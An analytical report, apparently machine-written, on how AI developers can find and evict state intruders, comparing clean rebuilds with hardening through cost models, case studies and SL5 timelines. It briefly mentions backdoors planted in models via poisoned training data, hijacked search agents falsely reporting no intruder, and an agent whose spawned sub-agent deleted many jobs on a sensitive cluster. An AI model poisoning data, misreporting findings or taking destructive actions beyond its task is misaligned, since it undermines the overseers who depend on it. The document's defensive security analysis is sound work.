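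Neither test measures how often an agent with no alert or lead would miss an intruder completely, which is what a developer most needs to know. A benchmark described in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025, since updated) comes closer. Agents had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints, and the leading models of the time did very badly. GPT-6 Astra's result in the other test suggests that newer models might do better, but that test supplied leads.

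An agent can detect an intruder by finding only one of the intruder's actions, but to establish that the intruder has gone, it has to find nearly all of the actions that created a way back. An 80 per cent success rate could therefore be excellent for detection but too low for declaring an eviction complete.

A searching agent also needs permission to read much of the company's records. An intruder who took control of it could read them, or make it report that it had found no intruder. The developer could reduce this risk by running the agent on separate machines with copied logs, and by having a second team search with different tools.

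### What a developer could honestly claim

A developer can't truthfully say that no state has ever been in its network, but it can make narrower claims and publish enough about its methods for others to judge those claims.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| We found no sign of an intruder in these systems between these dates | A list of the systems, records and methods | The intruder was somewhere else, or entered earlier |
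| We know how this intruder got in and have closed that route | Records going back to the first entry | The intruder made another route |
| Our searchers found 60 of 100 planted footholds | A secret test by an outside red team | A state may hide better than the red team did |
| These servers started with the software we approved | Attestation, and independent builds of the software | The approved software is malicious, or an intruder has a valid account |
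| An outside assessor has given its full findings to the government | Confirmation from both | The assessor had the same blind spots as the company |

The last claim would address part of Cantwell's complaint without giving attackers a list of weaknesses. The developer could also publish its estimate of the remaining risk, such as one chance in seven, and the assumptions behind it. Outsiders who disagree with the starting figure could then substitute their own.

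Every claim also needs a date, because a new intruder could get in the day after the search ends. Some claims also depend on earlier decisions, such as how long to keep logs. Even with many investigators, a developer that keeps only 90 days of logs will rarely be able to say how an intruder got in two years ago.

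## Is it better to build a clean isolated system or harden the existing one?

A clean build gives better protection against an intruder who is already inside, but it costs more and takes longer, and the intruder can still get in with files that staff bring over. Hardening works sooner and disrupts research less, but may leave an old foothold in place. Most AI developers should probably build a clean enclave for their most valuable models and harden the office network. Google and Microsoft both chose to harden after serious intrusions. The US government's personnel office, OPM, tried to replace its network and gave up.

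### The argument for a clean build

Harris and Harris argue that an American project to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would need a new data centre with "security baked in from the ground up". One reason is that some protections are part of the building. Computers give off faint radio signals, sounds and vibrations, from which a spy may be able to work out an encryption key or other secrets. Defences include shielding the rooms and keeping the servers well away from the walls. Harris and Harris think developers can't add these to an existing data centre to the necessary standard. They also want new sites to be far from cities, so that a surveillance team would find it harder to hide.

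An AI security expert said that reaching SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years. The expert added that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres, and several other specialists agreed. Edouard Harris warned in an interview with Perrigo that the industry could end up with dozens of "stranded assets", data centres that nobody can upgrade to the required level.

Another argument for building a new network is that defenders have much less to check. They only have to control what they bring into it, whereas cleaning the old network requires finding everything an intruder left there.

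### The argument for hardening

A data centre can take well over a year to build, while a company can start requiring a second factor at login within weeks. Harris and Harris accept that if the need for strong security becomes clear only shortly before superintelligence arrives, the only option will be to upgrade existing sites in a hurry. They also accept that security slows research, and that losing the lead to China through such delays would be as bad as losing it to theft. Some researchers might refuse to move to a remote site and work under surveillance.

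A new building also doesn't remove risks in the equipment. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors the machine and keeps running when the server is off. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of these chips, and they expect China to target it. A state that had compromised ASPEED could reach both old and new data centres. Thiergart and colleagues add that today's AI chips lack some of the protections SL5 requires.

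The developer's people, code and data have to move into the new system. If they bring the intruder with them, the developer has paid for a new system that is also compromised.

### Google after Operation Aurora

Google responded to the 2009 Aurora intrusion by redesigning access across its existing systems, in a programme called BeyondCorp. Most companies rely on a firewall around their internal network, but an attacker who gets past it has fairly easy access to what is inside, as Ward (2014) explains in *BeyondCorp*. Google no longer trusts a computer simply because it is on the internal network, and its systems now check both the user and the device before allowing access to an application.

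According to *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017), Google considered restricting its old network one application at a time, but decided this would be hard to coordinate and might interrupt people's work. Instead it set up a second, restricted network in its final form and moved computers onto it in stages. A program on each computer recorded which connections the new network would have blocked, and if there were none, Google could move the computer automatically. Applications that didn't work on the new network got temporary exceptions, but only if their owners had a definite plan to fix them.

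Once the main web applications were ready, this process moved more than half of Google's computers within a year. The groundwork had taken much longer. Introducing the system that checks each device as it connects took several years alone. Staff seem to have coped well, since the change accounted for 0.8 per cent of the problems technical support handled at first and only 0.3 per cent later.

Peck and colleagues worked for Google and measured disruption, not how many intruders the change removed. Google moved existing computers, so a program hidden on a laptop could have moved with it. The intruder could then have reached less from that laptop but would still have had a foothold.

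### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after discovering that Storm-0558 had been reading its customers' email. By April 2025, it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the initiative, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, which would cost about $6.2 billion at $200,000 per year, so hardening an existing system can be expensive. An AI developer with a few thousand staff would have far less to fix.

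Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, gives the latest figures. Phishing-resistant login now protects 99.97 per cent of the company's combinations of user and device. Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications, and it blocks 83 per cent of its automated build systems from downloading packages from unapproved sources. Three of the initiative's objectives have reached their targets, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

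Removing unused applications addresses the weakness that let Midnight Blizzard read Microsoft's email through a forgotten test application. But these are Microsoft's own figures, and they count protections rather than intruders. An intruder needs only one exception, and in a company with 500,000 combinations of user and device, the unprotected 0.03 per cent would be 150. After more than two and a half years, Microsoft still hadn't met its targets for 15 of the 18 objectives in its summary.

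### The Shell project

After OPM learned of an intrusion in March 2014, it also planned at first to harden its existing network. During the upgrade, it decided it would be better to move everything into a new environment, which it called the Shell. The Shell would run in two commercial data centres and accept only applications that staff had rebuilt to meet its security standards.

In *Flash Audit Alert*, OPM's inspector general, McFarland (2015), agreed with the goal but warned of a high risk of failure. OPM had started without a full list of the systems it needed to move. Its $93 million estimate covered urgent repairs to the old network and building the new one, but not moving any applications. OPM expected the move to take 18 to 24 months, but moving a single financial system a few years earlier had taken two years and cost over $30 million, and McFarland considered that project relatively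 well managed. If the money ran out halfway, OPM would have to maintain two environments indefinitely, and both might become less secure.

That danger remained a year later. *Second Interim Status Report* (Vint, 2016) found that OPM had never properly compared the Shell with other options, and that officials called their cost estimates for the move "best guesses". OPM was spending about $25 million a year to maintain the new environment. For 2017 to 2020, it set aside only 20 to 25 per cent of the project's IT budget for updating and moving applications. The rest was for running and securing the old and new environments side by side.

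The main contractor suddenly went out of business that same month, May 2016. OPM closed both data centres and abandoned the project, according to OPM Office of the Inspector General's *U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Fiscal Year 2017 IT Modernization Expenditure Plan* (2018). Some of the spending was still useful, because OPM installed many of the Shell's security tools in its old network.

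The Shell is a warning about planning rather than proof that clean builds don't work. OPM had to rewrite old mainframe programs before moving them, and it was paying for data centres it wouldn't otherwise have needed. An AI developer has newer software and regularly builds new clusters anyway, so most of its extra cost is in securing the next one. It could still end up like OPM if researchers kept finding reasons to leave tools on the old network.

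### Destroying equipment over a minor infection

The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a smaller American agency with about 170 staff, paid for a rebuild it didn't need. In December 2011 the government warned EDA's parent department, Commerce, of a possible malware infection affecting EDA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA found the infected machine, cleaned it and had it working again by 12 January, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US government agency spent $3 million on phantom malware*.

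EDA misunderstood the warning and believed malware had spread throughout its systems. On 24 January it asked the department to disconnect them, which cut its staff off from email and their regional databases. It then set out to replace all of its IT equipment. *Malware Infections on EDA's Systems Were Overstated* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2013) found no evidence of a widespread infection. The department eventually stepped in and used its existing IT services to restore nearly all of EDA's systems in just over five weeks.

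Fox News lists what EDA spent, according to the audit:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Temporary IT systems | $1.06 million |
| Security contractor | $823,000 |
| Help with a long-term replacement | $688,000 |
| Destroying the equipment | $4,300 |
| Value of the equipment destroyed | $170,000 |

EDA spent about $2.7 million in total, or $16,000 per employee. CNNMoney (2013) put this at half of the agency's annual IT budget. EDA destroyed items including televisions, cameras, keyboards and mice, although investigators identified only six infected components, all easily repairable. It stopped destroying equipment in August 2012 because it had run out of money, which saved another $3 million worth.

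Replacing the computers might have been reasonable if EDA had faced the attack it believed it faced. Its mistake was to act on that belief for months without checking it. An AI developer can afford $16,000 per employee much more easily, but it should still find out what it can about a suspected intrusion before it stops work on a model.

### How a clean migration works

A careful developer would move into a new system roughly as follows. An intruder has a chance to follow at every step.

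1. The developer buys new servers and network equipment and records who has custody of each item from the factory onwards. Somebody could still alter a chip at the factory, before the records begin.
2. Inside the new system, staff set up a separate identity provider and check each person's identity face to face before creating an account. This shuts out stolen passwords and invented users, but not a real employee who works for a foreign government.
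3. Administrators receive computers that have never been connected to the office network. If someone downloads the first software for them on an office laptop, an intruder there could alter it. It is safer to use a new computer on a different internet connection, and to check the software's digital fingerprint against a copy from another source.
4. Engineers review the source code and rebuild every program from it, leaving the old finished programs behind. A reviewer may miss a deliberate flaw, and the compiler that rebuilds the programs could itself contain malicious code.
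5. Staff get fresh copies of training data from the original sources where they can, and screen the rest. Some poisoned documents will probably pass the screening.
6. Approved files enter through a one-way link, such as an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Nothing can leave through the link, but a malicious file can enter as easily as a harmless one.

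A one-way link is still a network connection, so a strictly air-gapped cluster would need staff to carry files in on drives. Staff could destroy each drive afterwards so that no data leaves on it.

Reviewing the code may take the most skilled work. Ten megabytes of source code is roughly 250,000 lines. If an engineer can review 200 lines an hour, the review takes 1,250 hours, or about eight weeks for four people. That doesn't include the outside packages the code depends on, which may be much larger. AI models can read code far faster, but the developer should run them outside the old network because an intruder there could change the models' instructions or findings.

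The developer's existing models are also a possible source of contamination. Developers often use one model to write or select training data for the next, so a hidden behaviour in the old model could influence the new one even if nobody copies its weights. A former Israeli intelligence hacker told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American "AI superweapon" with a Chinese or Russian backdoor, which a state could plant by altering the training data. A new building would not prevent this if the developer brought in the altered data.

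### When rebuilding is worth the cost

A simple rule can help a developer choose. Let *p* be the chance that an intruder is in the present network. Let *h* be the chance that the intruder survives hardening, and *c* the chance that they follow the developer into the clean build. *L* is the loss if the intruder is still there when the valuable model exists. The expected loss is *phL* after hardening and *pcL* after rebuilding, so rebuilding pays if

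*p*(*h* − *c*)*L* > *K*,

where *K* is the extra cost of rebuilding, including any delay to research.

With *p* = 0.3, *h* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the chance that an intruder remains is 15 per cent after hardening and 3 per cent after rebuilding, a difference of 12 percentage points. If rebuilding costs $1 billion more than hardening, it is worth the money only when the loss would exceed about $8.3 billion. The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs.

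| Assumption | *p* | *h* | *c* | Reduction in risk | Loss above which an extra $1 billion pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 points | $8.3 billion |
| Intrusion is less likely | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 points | $25 billion |
| Intrusion is almost certain | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 38 points | $2.6 billion |
| Hardening works better | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 points | $33 billion |
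| Migration is careless | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 points | $33 billion |

A careless migration loses three quarters of the benefit, so a developer might gain more from careful reviews and screening than from a better building.

All of these inputs are guesses. Gladstone's claim that China is inside every leading developer would put *p* close to 1, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. A developer could learn something about *h* by having a red team plant footholds before the hardening and counting how many survive. It could test *c* by hiding harmless marked files in the old network and checking which ones turn up in the new one. The cost should be the easiest input to estimate, but OPM got it badly wrong.

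The loss is the hardest to agree on, partly because the developer wouldn't bear all of it. If a stolen model cost $200 million to train and the developer counts only that, the 12-point reduction in risk is worth $24 million, which wouldn't pay for much of a data centre. The case for rebuilding usually depends on harm to other people, such as a hostile state gaining a military advantage. A company could therefore reasonably decide to harden its existing system even when rebuilding would be better for the public. Harris and Harris want the government to pay for security in a national project because investors have too little reason to.

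The rule also assumes that an intruder who remains will cause the full loss. If the intruder has only a one-in-four chance of getting the model out, *L* should be a quarter as large. The rule also leaves out the risk of new intruders, which should be lower in a well-designed clean system.

If the new system takes two years to build, the developer will be working in the old one until then, so it has to do some hardening even if it decides to rebuild. For this reason, McFarland supported OPM's urgent repairs to its old network, though he criticised the plan for the work that followed.

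### A clean enclave beside a hardened office

A developer can avoid much of the cost by rebuilding only the part that holds the most valuable models, as the SL5 draft proposes with its weight enclaves. Suppose the enclave costs an extra $200 million instead of $1 billion. Staff would still move files into it from the old office network, so *c* might be 0.2 instead of 0.1. The risk then falls by 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 9 percentage points.

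If the possible loss is $5 billion, the enclave reduces the expected loss by $450 million and costs $200 million, so it is worth building. The full rebuild costs $1 billion, which is more than the $600 million by which it reduces the expected loss. It also costs $800 million more than the enclave and lowers the risk by only another 3 percentage points, so it becomes the better choice only if the possible loss exceeds about $27 billion.

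This comparison covers only what the enclave protects. Research plans, unpublished methods and staff email would mostly stay in the office network, where an intruder already inside could still read them. The developer would have to harden that network too, perhaps by moving computers in stages as Google did, or bring more of its research into the clean system.

The enclave has to contain the training cluster, which may have 100,000 chips, but it can still have few users, programs and connections to other systems, which makes it easier to check. Since the developer needs new chips for its next model anyway, it can set up the enclave when they arrive instead of trying to clean the cluster it already has.

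Harris and Harris recommend starting with a prototype with one AI chip or a group of eight. A developer could set it up quickly, have a red team attack it, and fix the weaknesses the team finds before building the full cluster.

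## What must a developer do early if it plans to tighten security later?

A developer that plans to tighten security later must start early on anything it can't buy or reconstruct afterwards. That means keeping logs for years, recording who has handled its hardware and keys, and limiting what suppliers can access. Buildings, chips and staff vetting take so long that work on them must also start before a dangerous model exists. Anthropic's current policy ties the strongest security it recommends to capabilities that may arrive with little warning, and doesn't explicitly call for a search for intruders first.

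### When developers' policies call for more security

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. It took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The policy pairs dangerous capabilities with protections, and its threshold for automated research matters most here. Anthropic will consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is probably due to automated research.

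Anthropic thinks a developer at that point would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It recommends this for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow it alone. It argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead with weak protections. Anthropic does commit to delaying development if it clearly leads its competitors. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

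Anthropic's plans for this threshold include central logs of all critical AI development and ambitious research projects on security. It publishes target dates in a separate roadmap, whose goals "are not hard commitments". In February 2026, for example, it set a target of January 2027 for getting better at finding ways around its models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October.

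Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, was stricter about timing. As a rule, Anthropic could store or deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only once the next set of protections, called ASL-3, was in place. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3.)

The automated-research threshold leaves little time to prepare. A developer learns that AI can replace its researchers only when it has such an AI or, at best, when it expects one soon. That isn't enough time to build a data centre. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding protections.

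The policy's table of thresholds has no explicit instruction to look for existing intruders before adding protections. RAND's SL4 measures do include a continuous search, so a developer that followed the industry recommendation in full would carry one out.

Nevo criticised the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in 2025, which both companies may have revised since. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2) on RAND's scale, which doesn't include searches for intruders until SL3. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

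### Where security stands now

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to the security level it would need against a capable state. Security reviews placed both companies at or just below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' defences, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The Financial Times report came after American officials revealed that both companies had developed software that can break some of the encryption protecting banking and national security information (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

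Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access, all of which could slow their research. Rosen also wants the government to give them classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

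Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to stop. Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. This matters for pre-positioning because a recruited engineer may still have access after the developer moves to an isolated cluster.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder because it is adding computing sites from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off easier ways to copy a model's abilities. Its report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people and hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten, so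 outsiders can't judge how complete these controls are.

### Could a developer switch on SL5 in six months?

The six-month activation that Thiergart and colleagues propose depends on developers doing the slow work in advance. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page from their non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, gives a range of three to six months. The group thinks that without such an effort, developers will probably reach SL5 only after AI has automated AI research.

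Postponing tighter security lets researchers keep working quickly until the developer decides to impose it, but a lot has to be ready by then. For example, chip makers must include security features before they finalise a design, so a developer that asks for them too late has to wait for another generation of chips.

The developer also needs to have vetted staff ready. The draft lets only people with the highest of five levels of vetting enter the secured rooms without an escort. Under the two-person rule, keeping one room in use around the clock would take 336 hours of their time a week (168 × 2), or at least nine people working 40 hours each. They would also have to escort everyone else who came in, including staff with the second-highest level of vetting.

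Six months is enough for a serious search of the old network but leaves little time for anything else. In the invented example above, defenders who watched an intruder for 12 weeks had a 92 per cent chance of finding all five footholds. After the SolarWinds attack, CISA's instructions allowed up to five days offline and 60 days to tighten administrators' accounts. Together, these periods come to 149 days (84 + 5 + 60), or about five months. The same security staff would also have to review code, check data and create accounts for the clean system.

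If a developer skipped the search and relied on the clean system to keep intruders out, it would be moving files out of a network it hadn't checked, without knowing which plans an intruder had read. A three-month activation would make this shortcut very tempting.

### Counting back from the date of need

A developer can work out when to begin by counting back:

latest start = date protection is needed − (building time + migration time + checking time).

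A developer that needs SL5 on 1 January 2029, within the Task Force's target period, should have started 39 months earlier, in October 2025. This assumes two years for building, because the expert estimate for reaching SL4 was at least one and a half to two years. It also assumes a year for migration, since Google moved more than half of its computers to its new network in about that time. The remaining three months are for one full test and repairs, because Nevo recommends that government hackers test the most important AI systems every quarter.

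The developer can save time by having engineers review code, set up the new login system and practise moving files while builders finish the site. If the engineers complete nine months of the migration this way, the total falls to 30 months.

| | One step after another | Nine months of migration during construction |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 39 months | 30 months |
| Latest start if needed in January 2029 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
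| Latest start if needed in January 2028 | October 2024 | July 2025 |
| Delay if work starts in January 2027 and protection is needed in January 2029 | 15 months | 6 months |
| Delay if work starts in January 2027 and protection is needed in January 2028 | 27 months | 18 months |

The schedule in the right-hand column is also a version of the Task Force's plan. The site is ready after two years. The developer then decides to activate SL5, and spends three months finishing the migration and three months testing. On these figures, the developer can activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, but only if it has already done most of the migration by then.

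Valuable models could quite plausibly arrive a year earlier than a developer expects. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested AI could build its own successor even sooner.

These durations are rough. Google is far larger than an AI enclave would be, but it had spent years preparing. The two-year figure was a minimum for SL4, and Nevo's proposed national effort to make SL5 possible would take two to three years. If RAND's estimate of about five years is right, a developer that needs SL5 in January 2029 should have started in January 2024. But a developer that is already building a suitable data centre has done part of the first step.

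A developer can also delay its model to postpone when it needs tighter security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 30 November 2026) reports that the company might wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model, EconoTimes reports. Both measures could help with a last check. But a developer whose security is 18 months late would need 13 six-week delays to make up the time, and competitors would be catching up in the meantime.

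### What to start first

The most urgent measures are those that preserve evidence or limit what intruders can learn, because later spending cannot fully make up for their absence. The table lists them roughly in order of how much harm a delay would do.

| Measure | What the developer loses by waiting | Can it recover later? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for years in a separate store | Evidence of how an intruder got in and what they took | No, once the logs are gone |
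| Limit suppliers' access and data | Control over what suppliers already hold | No |
| Record every signing key and application permission | Knowledge of what an intruder could have copied | Partly, by replacing every key it can find |
| Record digital fingerprints of code and training data | Evidence of when a file changed | Partly, from old backups |
| Track who has handled each device | Assurance that nobody altered it | Only by buying new hardware |
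| Ask chip makers for security features | Influence over the next design | In a later generation |
| Set up a separate identity system | Time to test it before the migration | Yes, but a rushed team may copy old accounts |

The first step is to keep logs, because a later search for intruders depends on them and they are cheap to store. A developer that collects one terabyte of logs a day and stores them all at $20 per terabyte per month would spend about $400,000 over three years. These figures are assumptions, but even ten times that total would be small compared with the cost of a secure cluster.

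Suppose the developer deletes logs after 90 days until it decides to activate SL5 in July 2028. By January 2029, its logs will go back about nine months. If it had stopped deleting them in January 2027, they would go back more than two years. The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for 393 days on average, so nine months of logs would often not cover the intruder's arrival.

Anthropic has already had this problem on a smaller scale. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it because it has no record of what the agents did.

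In another case, Anthropic failed for 11 months to apply its biological-weapons filters to traffic from the outside firms that rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could later search them with a newer model, and it found no evidence of worrying misuse. A developer that keeps its security logs could search them in the same way with future models.

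Some early measures are already common. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls, many of which were in place by then. The list included central log storage, staff computers bought directly from vetted manufacturers, records of where software came from, and fake model weights to catch intruders. A developer still has to decide how long to keep the logs, and whether its hardware records should cover servers as well as laptops from the start.

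A developer can delay other measures and lose little. Guards, a ban on phones and the two-person rule all work from the day they begin. The developer can also choose the exact bandwidth limit late, provided it has already installed the hardware that enforces it. These measures disrupt research more than keeping logs does, which is a good reason to delay them until they are needed to protect the model.

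### Is there a case for waiting?

The best argument for waiting is that a clean system may make much of the early work unnecessary. A developer could spend years improving an office network that will never hold its most valuable models. Early controls also become outdated. A tool bought in 2027 may not detect the methods intruders use in 2029, and an enclave built with today's chips would lack protections that SL5 requires.

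Early planning can help an intruder able to read the plans for the secure cluster. Writing the design shortly before construction would give them less time to study it.

The chance that a clean build will replace the old network is a good argument against buying expensive controls for it. If a control costs $10 million and there is a 70 per cent chance that a clean build will make it useless, it would have to save more than $33 million in the remaining cases to be worth buying. At the same odds, logs costing $400,000 would have to save only about $1.3 million.

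The argument for waiting is much weaker for the records, because a clean build makes them more useful. They can show which files are safe to bring across, which suppliers to replace and whether an intruder has read the plans. The danger to the plans is real, but the design team can avoid it without waiting by working from the start on new computers that have separate accounts and have never been connected to the office network.
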